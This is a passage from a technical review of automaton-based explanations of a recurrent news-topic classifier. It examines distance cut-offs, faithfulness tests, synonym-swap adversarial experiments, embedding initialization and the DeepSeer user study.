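None of these references can separate the effect of the task from the effect of the text. News titles use words differently from Wikipedia, so a network trained on them might disagree with GloVe whatever labels it learned to predict. A better control would be a second network trained on the same titles with different labels, such as whether each title reports good or bad news. The investigator would extract an automaton from each network and compare the two sets of transition distances.

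If "therapy" and "rice" were close in the topic network and far apart in the other network, the topic labels would be a likely cause. Some of the errors that make rare words look alike would affect both networks, so these errors would be less likely to appear as disagreement. However, the comparison would no longer involve ordinary meaning. The investigator would also need to train a third network on topics, from different random starting weights, to measure how much two networks disagree when their task is the same.

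#### Which reference to use

The right reference depends on the type of pair. A collaborative pair is surprising only if the words are unrelated, so a measure of relatedness such as GloVe is reasonable. Such a measure places "lung" and "disease" close together, which excludes that trivial pair. Hill and colleagues suggest that models of association may suit topic classification better than models of similarity.

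An adversarial pair is surprising only if its words have similar meanings. Checking this requires a reference for similarity, such as a counter-fitted embedding followed by human ratings of the shortlist. Wei and colleagues use GloVe for both collaborative and adversarial pairs, which makes the collaborative pairs more reliable than the adversarial ones.

However, no reference is completely neutral. Mrkšić and colleagues point out that similarity can depend on the application. For example, a program that books restaurants must not confuse "Chinese" and "Indian", because they are competing choices. Likewise, a person sorting newspaper articles by section would put "lakers" and "wozniacki" together, as the network does. The pair shows that the network's grouping suits its task, but not that the grouping would puzzle a person doing the same job.

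### The cut-offs

Wei and colleagues require a transition distance of at most 0.012 and a reference distance of at least 0.1 for a collaborative pair. For an adversarial pair, they require a transition distance of at least 0.01 and a reference distance of at most 0.2. They set the last limit fairly high so that the words would not be too similar. As a result, the two definitions overlap:

| Transition distance | Reference distance below 0.1 | Between 0.1 and 0.2 | Above 0.2 |
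|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | neither | collaborative | collaborative |
| Between 0.01 and 0.012 | adversarial | both | collaborative |
| Above 0.012 | adversarial | adversarial | neither |

Two words in the middle cell count as both close and far apart on each measure. The overlap is narrow in transition distance, but it means the cut-offs don't define "close" and "far".

#### What the distances are divided by

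The size of these numbers depends on how Wei and colleagues scale their distances. With 40 states, every transition distance is below 0.006 under their stated definition, so every pair of words would be close enough to be collaborative and none would be far enough apart to be adversarial.

The published adversarial pairs must therefore come from a different calculation or a smaller automaton. The definition allows distances of 0.01 only if the automaton has 27 states or fewer, or 19 or fewer if the static probability is 0.4. The figure of 40 clusters comes from the tests of the extraction method, and Wei and colleagues don't restate it when they introduce the word pairs. Their paper links to a GitHub repository whose description names the 2022 extraction paper instead of the 2023 one.

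If the distance is instead a root mean square, which takes the square root after dividing, distances in a 40-state automaton could reach 0.22, or 0.13 with a static probability of 0.4. On this scale, 0.01 is a very low threshold for "far apart". Two words that behave identically in 39 states and lead to different destinations in the remaining state are 0.6 × √2/40, or 0.021, apart. Two rare words that each occur once, in different states and with different destinations, are about 0.05 apart. Chance alone could therefore satisfy the transition half of the adversarial definition for a large part of the vocabulary. The collaborative limit of 0.012 is much stricter, at least for common words.

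#### The same question for GloVe

The scaling of the reference distance is also unclear. University of Toronto's *GloVe Vectors*, a set of course notes, gives distances between 100-coordinate vectors from the 2014 release. The table adds what they would be under each calculation:

| Pair | Straight-line distance | Divided by 100 | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 2.68 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
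| white, black | 3.17 | 0.032 | 0.32 |
| cat, kitten | 4.45 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| cat, bike | 6.02 | 0.060 | 0.60 |
| cat, neuron | 7.57 | 0.076 | 0.76 |

If the distances are divided by 100, all five pairs are close enough to be adversarial, even "cat" and "neuron". With the root mean square, all five are far enough apart to be collaborative, including "cat" and "dog". The cut-offs are therefore not useful for these vectors with either calculation.

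Wei and colleagues don't say which GloVe release they used or how many coordinates its vectors had, and either could change the figures. They might also have rescaled every vector to length one. If so, with 100 coordinates and distance measured as a root mean square, a distance of 0.1 would correspond to a cosine of 0.5, a sensible minimum for a collaborative pair. But no two vectors could be more than 0.2 apart, so every pair would count as close enough to be adversarial.

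#### Using ranks instead

Using ranks would avoid the scaling problem. A researcher could call a pair collaborative if it is among the closest 1% of pairs in transition distance and among the most distant 10% in GloVe. Changing the divisor or the static probability would not change this selection.

If the two rankings were unrelated, 0.1% of all pairs would meet both conditions by chance, or about 206,000 pairs in the news vocabulary. Seven convincing examples are easy to find in a list that long. A random sample of the selected pairs, reported with the number selected and the number expected by chance, would be stronger evidence.

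### Words that the network ignores

A pair can also meet the definition of a collaborative pair because neither word matters. Suppose "thursday" and "several" both occur in every state of the automaton and always leave that state unchanged. Both have the identity matrix as their transition matrix, so their transition distance is zero. If they are far apart in GloVe, they form a perfect collaborative pair.

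Wei and colleagues describe collaborative pairs as synonyms for the task. For two ignored words, this is correct in the sense that swapping them would make no difference to the automaton. But it suggests that the network has learned something the words have in common, when it has learned only that neither helps to identify the topic. These pairs could outnumber the interesting ones, since 1,000 ignored words form 499,500 pairs. The rule for missing rows increases the number of words that look ignored, because it gives each filled row a 70% chance of leaving the state unchanged.

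This problem mostly does not affect the published collaborative pairs. Every pair except "lakers" and "wozniacki" includes at least one of the ten most influential words for its topic. The influence score comes from the transition matrix, so a word whose matrix is close to that of "therapy" should usually have a similar score.

#### An influence threshold

A simple remedy is to require a minimum influence from both words, which would exclude "thursday" and "several". The length of a word's influence score, taken as a vector, measures its overall influence. Wei and colleagues already use this length to choose which words to replace when they try to mislead the network.

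It would also exclude words whose effects cancel on average. In the invented automaton with the states "health", "undecided" and "sport", the word "instead" switches the topic but has an influence score of zero. Averaging the size of each shift, without regard to its direction, solves this:

M(w) = Σᵢ uᵢ Σⱼ E_w[i, j] |ρⱼ − ρᵢ|

As before, uᵢ is the frequency of state i and ρᵢ is its list of class probabilities. The vertical bars stand for the length of the difference between two such lists. The two measures give these values for the invented automaton:

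| Word | Length of the influence score | Average size of shift, M(w) |
|---|---|---|
| "clinic" | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| "instead" | 0 | 0.51 |
| "the" | 0 | 0 |

"Clinic" has the same value on both measures because it only moves the state towards health. The drawback of M(w) is that random movements between neighbouring clusters add to it instead of cancelling, so even a word the network ignores will score slightly above zero in practice. An investigator could set the threshold just above the scores of words such as "of" and "the", but would still miss a word like "not" if it changes the hidden state but not the output.

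#### Adversarial pairs with one ignored word

An adversarial pair can include one ignored word but not two, because the matrices of two ignored words are too similar. In the pair "wall" and "behind", "wall" is strong evidence of business news, and "behind" probably has little effect on the predicted topic. If so, the pair shows only that "wall" has more influence than "behind", which their influence scores would show without GloVe. The pair "exercise" and "sports" is more informative because each word is evidence for a different topic.

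"Open" could belong in either group, because the network might ignore it or might have learned to associate it with sport from titles about tennis and golf tournaments. The influence score of "open" for sport could show which is true, but its distance from "windows" can't. Publishing both words' influence scores with every pair would let readers check this themselves.

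## Testing the explanations against the network's behaviour

The pair "therapy" and "rice" describes the network only if the network responds to the two words in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how a model reaches its decisions, and plausible if people find it convincing. The pair may therefore be faithful even though it is implausible. The influential words that Wei and colleagues list for business news, such as "stocks" and "dollar", are plausible, but readers would find them just as convincing if the network ignored both words.

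Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, since anyone who could judge that would already understand the model. They also warn against measuring how well people perform with the explanation's help. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, so their performance would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

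An explanation is simpler than its model and will be wrong somewhere, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input. Researchers have not settled on a way to do this, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures apply to explanations that pick out a few important words. Sufficiency keeps only those words and checks that the model still gives its original answer, while comprehensiveness deletes them and checks that the answer becomes less likely. Suppose a title contains both "cancer" and "asthma", and either word is enough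 for the model to give the health label. An explanation that picks only "cancer" does well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because deleting "cancer" leaves "asthma" in the title.

### What agreement on whole titles leaves out

If an explanation is itself a model, researchers usually test it by comparing its outputs with the original model's. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists 34 works that do this. The consistency rate is one such test, and the best automaton for the news titles reached 84%. Because that figure is about titles, it does not directly test the contrastive pairs, which are claims about words.

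An extracted automaton can have a consistency rate of 100% and still give the wrong distances between words. In the small automaton with the states "none", "some" and "enough", "hospital" leads from "some" to "enough", while "care" leaves "some" unchanged. Suppose that real titles use "care" only as their first topical word, when the automaton is still in "none". An extraction program that wrongly made "care" lead from "some" to "enough" would still label every real title correctly. But the distance between "care" and "hospital" would be 0 instead of 1.4, so the two words would look like perfect synonyms.

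This can happen because the two measures weight the rows of a matrix differently. All 41 rows count equally towards the transition distance, but a row affects the consistency rate only when a test title uses it. For most words, a rule filled in most of the rows, and few test titles use the rows it filled in.

An error in one rare word's matrix barely lowers the consistency rate. Half of the news vocabulary occurs about twice or less in the 20,000 training titles, and a word that occurs twice there should occur in about one of the 8,000 test titles. If its matrix is completely wrong, the consistency rate falls by about 0.01 percentage points. Around 80 such words could each make one title inconsistent before the rate fell by one point. Rare words matter more as a group, because by Zipf's law the rarer half of the vocabulary makes up about 7% of the text. But a title with a rare word also contains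 more common words, which may determine the label without it.

The automaton can treat a neutral word wrongly with little effect on the scores, even if the word is common. Suppose the network ignores "thursday", but the automaton always moves 10% of the probability to a state that gives sport a probability of 100%. A title with probabilities of 70% for health and 10% for sport would then get 63% and 19%. The label would still be health, so the error wouldn't affect the consistency rate. The Jensen-Shannon divergence would reflect the small difference, but its average over all titles wouldn't show which word had caused it.

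Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found that a simple model's average error can understate its error near the case it is meant to explain. He trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, chose 50 places where the network was almost undecided, and fitted a simple model to its outputs around each. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 close to the chosen place. Only about 4% of the test points lay that close, so they hardly affected the overall figure. Titles containing a rare word make up an even smaller share of the news data, so errors on them would affect an overall average even less.

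Burger also compares the error with that of a reference model:

skill = 1 − (error of the explanation) / (error of the reference)

Skill relative to a constant probability was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 near the chosen place. The same formula works for rates of disagreement. The news automaton disagrees with the network on 16% of titles and the version with uniform filling disagrees on 40%, so the automaton's skill relative to that version is 1 − 0.16/0.40 = 0.60. If a bag-of-words model disagreed with the network on only 20% of titles, the automaton's skill relative to that model would be 0.20.

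The choice of reference matters because a simple model can agree with a network mostly on the easy cases. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict quantities and found that a simple model could imitate a network closely without reproducing the network's advantage over simple models. In several cases, the imitation predicted the data less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. For news titles, the easy cases are probably those that class counts already predict, so an automaton could score well while missing whatever else the network had learned about a word.

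#### Unfamiliar sentences

Agreement on real titles may not carry over to altered ones such as "sports helps her age swimmingly". In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, and then simplified the vectors that attention uses to select earlier tokens. In one version, they replaced each vector with the nearest k-means centre, much as Wei and colleagues do with outputs. In another, they kept as few as four dimensions, and the simplified model still made almost the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. Both kinds of simplified model matched the original less well on new patterns, although the original handled those of familiar depth almost perfectly.

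They found a smaller gap in computer code where many local clues contribute to a prediction. News topics are probably more like such code than like brackets, so the automaton may do better on altered titles than the bracket results suggest. Wei and colleagues could check this by also measuring the consistency rate on altered titles.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that an imitation may contain features that the original lacks. One remedy it recommends is the interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and checks whether the model responds as the imitation predicts. An investigator could take two titles whose openings lead to the same abstract state, exchange the LSTM's hidden and cell states at that point, and let it process the rest of both titles. If the abstract state is a good summary,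 each ending should produce nearly the same output as it did before the exchange. This would test the abstract states, but testing a claim about words would require changing the words in the titles.

### The substitution test

The substitution test replaces one word with another in real titles and measures the effect on the network's output. Let C_a be a set of titles that contain the word a, and let R(c) be the network's class probabilities for the title c. Write c[a→b] for the same title with b in place of a. The effect of swapping the two words is then

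S(a, b) = ½ avg D(R(c), R(c[a→b])) + ½ avg D(R(c), R(c[b→a]))

The first average is over the titles in C_a, the second is over those in C_b, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Using both sets matters because "exercise" and "sports" occur in different kinds of title, and a word might have a large effect in one kind and none in the other.

The investigator computes S for many pairs of words and calculates its rank correlation with transition distance. If the explanation is faithful, S should be low for pairs that are close in transition distance and high for distant pairs. A weak correlation would be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, as would a high S for a supposed synonym pair such as "therapy" and "rice".

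Shanklin and colleagues describe a measure of faithfulness as three choices: which comparisons to make, how to score each one, and how to combine the scores. They apply this description to explanations of single predictions, but the substitution test requires the same choices.

The comparisons should use test titles, because the matrices come from the training titles. The word pairs should cover the whole range of transition distances, and each word should be common enough to appear in several titles. Pairs of rare words are worth testing separately to find out how common a word must be before its matrix is reliable.

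Investigators usually score a swap by comparing the final class probabilities. Comparing logits would also reveal effects that barely change the probabilities when the network is already confident. Investigators could also compare the probabilities immediately after the swapped word, but this could miss the effects of modifiers such as "not".

Averaging the scores can hide a word with two senses. If swapping "shot" for another word changes nothing in nine titles and reverses the label in the tenth, the average is low. Reporting both the average and the share of titles with a large change would reveal such cases.

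#### Checking the direction of a change

Transition distance has no direction. An automaton might correctly place "exercise" far from "sports" but be wrong about which topics the two words favour. To test this, an investigator can run the automaton on the same altered titles and compare the change it predicts with the network's actual change:

error = avg ‖ [A(c′) − A(c)] − [R(c′) − R(c)] ‖²

Here c′ is the altered title and A(c) is the automaton's list of class probabilities. Explanation infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues also examine, is a similar comparison for importance scores assigned to parts of an input. Unlike transition distance, the error takes into account that some states differ more than others.

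Both versions of the test need baselines, such as GloVe distance and the differences between two words' class counts or influence scores. If class counts predicted S as well as transition distance does, the automaton would be faithful in this respect but would add nothing beyond the counts.

The test takes little compute for a network of this size. With 1,000 pairs of words and 20 titles for each word, the network processes 40,000 altered titles, twice the size of the training set. The main limit is data, since few words occur in at least 20 test titles.

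#### Related experiments

No published study appears to have compared S with transition distance, but several use parts of the test. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) measures how often a model's output stays the same when a word is replaced by a synonym. It creates the synonyms by replacing half the occurrences of a word in an artificial language with a new word. In a harder version, the new word occurs in training only in very simple sequences. These experiments show whether a model has learned that two words are equivalent, but they don't test an explanation that predicts it.

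*Language Model Inversion* (2023) reports a measurement close to D. GPT-4 chose a word in each of 100 Wikipedia paragraphs and a close synonym to replace it, and the researchers measured how much the swap changed the next-token probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *Analyzing Semantic Change through Lexical Replacements* (2024) compares a word's internal representation with that of its replacement in the same sentence. Random replacements, included as a control, produced the largest distances. Elman's "zog" test also swapped a word throughout a text, but he examined hidden states rather than outputs.

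### "Exercise" and "sports"

Wei and colleagues carried out one substitution. For the title "exercise helps her age swimmingly", the network gave the label health a probability of 98.9%. When they replaced "exercise" with "sports", the most likely label became sport, at 92.7%.

The swap changed the odds between health and sport by a factor of more than 1,000. Before it, the other six classes shared 1.1% of the probability, so health was at least 90 times as likely as sport. Afterwards, sport was at least 12 times as likely as health. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs is at least 0.53, out of a maximum of 0.69.

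Wei and colleagues ran the network itself on both titles, so the result is direct evidence that the network treats "exercise" and "sports" very differently in this title. The result is also in the direction that the influence scores predict, since "exercise" has a high score for health and "sports" has a high score for sport.

But this is only one title, which the paper presents as an illustration rather than a random sample. Its remaining words, "helps her age swimmingly", give only weak clues to the topic, so the swapped word has an unusually large influence. The same swap might have had little effect in a title that also mentioned patients or a disease. Replacing "sports" with "exercise" in a sport title would show whether the difference holds in both directions. Class counts would probably have predicted the same change, so the example supports the explanation but does not show that the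 explanation needs an automaton.

### Replacing words to mislead the network

Wei and colleagues also ran an experiment with many substitutions. Its aim was to create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err while keeping their meaning. In each test title, they selected the one or two words with the longest influence scores and replaced them in three different ways:

- The GloVe method replaced each word with a synonym according to GloVe.
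- Weak adversarial pairs required a transition distance of at least 0.01 and a reference distance of at most 0.15 for the news titles or 0.12 for the comments.
- Strong adversarial pairs had the same minimum transition distance but allowed a reference distance of up to 0.18 for the news titles or 0.2 for the comments.

The attack success rate is the share of altered texts that misled the network into a wrong output:

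| Texts and number of words replaced | GloVe synonyms | Weak adversarial pairs | Strong adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, one word | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| News, two words | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Comments, one word | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Comments, two words | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The rates presumably exclude texts that the network had already mislabelled. It mislabelled 19% of unaltered titles, so if those errors counted, making no change would have scored higher than using one GloVe synonym.

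Adversarial pairs roughly doubled the success rate in every row. Requiring a large transition distance shouldn't help if these distances had no connection with the network's behaviour, so the experiment is somewhat like a substitution test. It is better evidence than the single title, but the three methods differ in more than transition distance, and the experiment lacks the controls needed to separate the possible causes.

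#### Words at the same reference distance

The adversarial replacements may change labels more often simply because they are further from the original words in meaning. Wei and colleagues give no distance limit for the GloVe synonyms, which may have been the nearest neighbours, while the adversarial pairs could be as far apart as their limit allowed. A worse synonym is more likely to change the label, whatever its transition distance.

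The table contains evidence of this effect. Weak and strong pairs have the same minimum transition distance and differ only in the limit on reference distance. Raising that limit from 0.15 to 0.18 increased the success rate on one-word swaps in news from 0.34 to 0.44. GloVe synonyms and weak pairs differed by 17 points, and a similar loosening could account for much of that gap. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the strong pairs change the meaning more and can cause grammatical problems.

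The minimum transition distance may also exclude few candidates, since chance alone could put many pairs of rare words more than 0.01 apart.

The same problem has arisen in research on adversarial examples. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two programs that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but it also accepted looser synonyms, so the published rates did not establish which program was better at finding effective swaps. When Morris and colleagues tested both search methods on a film review classifier with the same limits on synonyms, GeneticAttack's method succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose limits and by 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones.

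Morris and colleagues chose the strict limits so that people would agree on average that the altered text kept its meaning. Under these limits, TextFooler's success rate across five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Small changes in what counts as a synonym can therefore affect the success rate far more than the method of choosing one.

Wei and colleagues' experiment lacks a control that uses random words at the same reference distance. If an adversarial replacement for "exercise" is 0.14 away in GloVe, the control would be another word about 0.14 away, chosen without regard to transition distance. A success rate of 0.30 for the control words would leave only four percentage points for transition distance to explain, while a rate of 0.17 would be strong evidence that transition distances capture something about the network.

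The published experiment does not test the claim behind collaborative pairs. To test it, the investigator could also pick the replacement with the smallest transition distance among words at the same reference distance. If the claim is right, this replacement should change the label less often than a random word does.

#### Whether the label still holds

The success rate is also valid only if the altered title still belongs to its original class, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, "yemen" and "usa" are a published adversarial pair, but replacing "yemen" with "usa" could turn a world story into a US story. The network would then be right to change its label, but the experiment would count the new label as an error.

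Wei and colleagues say that even the strong pairs leave the correct label unchanged, but they report no human check. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) did such a check for four methods of replacing words. They used classifiers of news articles and Yelp reviews and asked people whether individual swaps preserved the meaning. TextFooler had the best ratings, but when people saw the surrounding text, they at least somewhat agreed that the meaning was preserved for only 24% of its swaps.

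A text with several changed words keeps its meaning only if every swap does. Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of successful examples that pass this test as

Σᵢ p(i) vⁱ

where p(i) is the share of examples with i changed words and v is the share of single swaps that preserve meaning. The result was between 1% and 4%, depending on the method. Wei and colleagues changed only one or two words, which helps. If their swaps were as good as TextFooler's, the formula would give 24% for one word and about 6% for two. They may well be worse, because TextFooler takes its candidates from a counter-fitted embedding, which separates opposites, and GloVe doesn't.

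Preserving a text's meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving its label, however. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative. The participants chose the dataset's label for 88.78% of original texts and 71.86% of texts altered by nine methods. The figure for TextFooler was 85.9%, not significantly lower than for the originals, although Hauser and colleagues had found that most of its word swaps changed the meaning. For the two worst methods, the figure was only 55.4%, not much better than guessing.

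Most altered reviews therefore kept their label, but the share depended heavily on the method. It isn't clear whether news titles would keep theirs more often. Topics are broad, so a change in meaning often stays within the same topic. But the titles are only a few words long, and Wei and colleagues replaced the most influential words, which a reader would also rely on.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) corrects the success rate by counting only the examples that annotators consider similar in meaning to the original. For the news titles, annotators could instead label the topic of each altered title. They would need to do this separately for each method, because looser limits probably produce more invalid titles. Suppose 90% of the successful GloVe swaps kept their correct label but only 45% of the successful weak pairs did. Both methods would then have a corrected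 rate of 0.15 for one-word swaps, and the weak pairs would lose their apparent advantage.

Human labels matter for testing the contrast with ordinary meaning. If readers would also move the title to another topic, the network has not departed from ordinary meaning, however faithful the automaton is. Readers' judgements of the title don't affect whether the automaton correctly predicts the network's response to "usa", and Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines would exclude such judgements from a test of faithfulness.

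### Training a new network with the transition matrices

The other published experiment uses the explanation to train new networks. Wei and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the news titles and the Wikipedia comments, starting each from one of three kinds of word vectors: the transition matrix embeddings (TMEs), GloVe vectors or random vectors. The networks that started from TMEs learned fastest on both datasets, as measured by test loss and accuracy. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the clearer meanings in the TMEs and take the result as confirmation that the embeddings capture what the task requires.

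One would expect a faster start even if the TMEs were a poor explanation, because they come from a network that had already learned the same task. That network was trained with the topic labels, so its outputs, and therefore the TMEs, contain information about which words go with which topics. GloVe and random vectors contain no information from the labels.

A word's influence score for a class is a weighted sum of the coordinates of its TME, with the same weights for every word. A new network given the TMEs can therefore recover the topic associations of all 20,317 words by learning one set of weights per class. A network given random vectors has to learn most of these associations word by word.

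Much cruder vectors would probably help as well. An investigator could represent each word by seven numbers, the share of its training occurrences in each topic. These vectors would also give the new network information from the labels, without an automaton or an explanation of how the first network works.

The problem is even easier to see if we shuffle the 1,681 coordinates of the TMEs in the same way for every word. Almost every entry would then describe the wrong transition, so anyone who read the vectors as matrices would be misled. But the scrambled vectors should speed up training just as much as the correct ones, because a new network starts with random weights on its inputs and the order of the coordinates makes no difference on average.

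*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute an explanation as well as support it. The initialization experiment could have failed if the TMEs had contained nothing useful, so it rules out that possibility. But it can't distinguish correct transition matrices from scrambled ones, and it doesn't test the distances between particular pairs of words, since a few hundred misleading distances between rare words would hardly slow training.

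Wei and colleagues also don't state whether the three kinds of vector had the same number of coordinates. If the GloVe and random vectors were shorter, input size could account for part of the difference. The approach has a practical drawback, because it requires a network fully trained for the task before training of the new one can begin.

The experiment would be more informative if it also used the class shares and the trained network's input vectors as starting points. If TMEs beat both, the automaton would have isolated something useful that those vectors lack. The substitution test would still be needed to assess faithfulness, since this result would only show usefulness.

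### DeepSeer

The most extensive user study of an automaton-like explanation of recurrent networks tested a different program. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that displays a network as a diagram of states and lists the words and phrases associated with each. The tool records the network's hidden states on the training data, reduces them to 20 dimensions and groups them into 40 clusters. Users can click on a state to see its typical words, or enter a sentence and see the network's provisional label after each word.

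Wang and colleagues measured how often the state diagram and the network gave the same label:

| Dataset | Number of classes | Agreement on training texts | Agreement on test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments, toxic or not | 2 | 99.88% | 99.88% |
| Quora questions, sincere or insincere | 2 | 97.30% | 97.04% |
| AG News, four topics | 4 | 86.28% | 85.59% |

These figures look better than the 84% and 94% of Wei and colleagues' automata, but they seem to come from an easier test. The published algorithm produces only the dimension reduction and the clusters, with no table of transition probabilities. DeepSeer apparently labels a new text by running the network to compute the hidden states and then looking up their clusters. If so, high agreement means that the cluster of the final hidden state is enough to identify the label. It doesn't test whether anyone could predict the sequence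 of states from the words. Wei and colleagues' automaton has to predict that sequence without the network, and its errors can accumulate from word to word.

#### The user study

Wang and colleagues then tested whether DeepSeer helps people understand a network. They recruited 28 graduate students with some experience of machine learning and gave each one a GRU trained on either the Quora questions or AG News. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model around it and scoring each word's importance. Participants had 30 minutes to explore the network and 10 minutes to explain five of its errors.

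| Average per participant | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanations of the five errors | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly identified as causes | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly identified as causes | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The difference was largest for AG News, where DeepSeer users gave 4.3 reasonable explanations and LIME users 1.1. DeepSeer users also offered 53 insights about the networks' general behaviour, and LIME users 21. One participant noticed that the word "football" moved the network towards sport, but that "UK" then moved it to a state for world news, where it stayed. An importance score for each word could not have described that sequence. But DeepSeer was more mentally demanding, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 compared with 4 for LIME.

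Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about user performance applies here, though less strongly than in their example of random highlights, because random highlights would not have helped these participants find the causes of errors. The weak point is how Wang and colleagues decided which answers were correct. Two of them worked out the cause of each error by inspecting the network's hidden states and the training data. DeepSeer displays both, while the LIME group could see the data but not the states. People who used DeepSeer were therefore more likely to reach the same conclusions as these two researchers, whether or not those conclusions were right.

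LIME was also a weak baseline for questions about general behaviour, because it is designed to explain single predictions. Wang and colleagues tried to include RNNVis, which would have been a closer comparison, but could not run it with current software.

A substitution test could have provided a more independent check on the explanations. In one of Wang and colleagues' illustrations, a network classifies a comment as negative until the word "quarters", then switches to positive. A hypothetical developer finds that 27 training comments containing this word are positive and one is negative, and concludes that the network has learned a false association. To test this conclusion, the developer could replace "quarters" with another noun in the same comment and run the network again. If the label stayed positive, the word would not be the cause, even if the state diagram suggested that it was.
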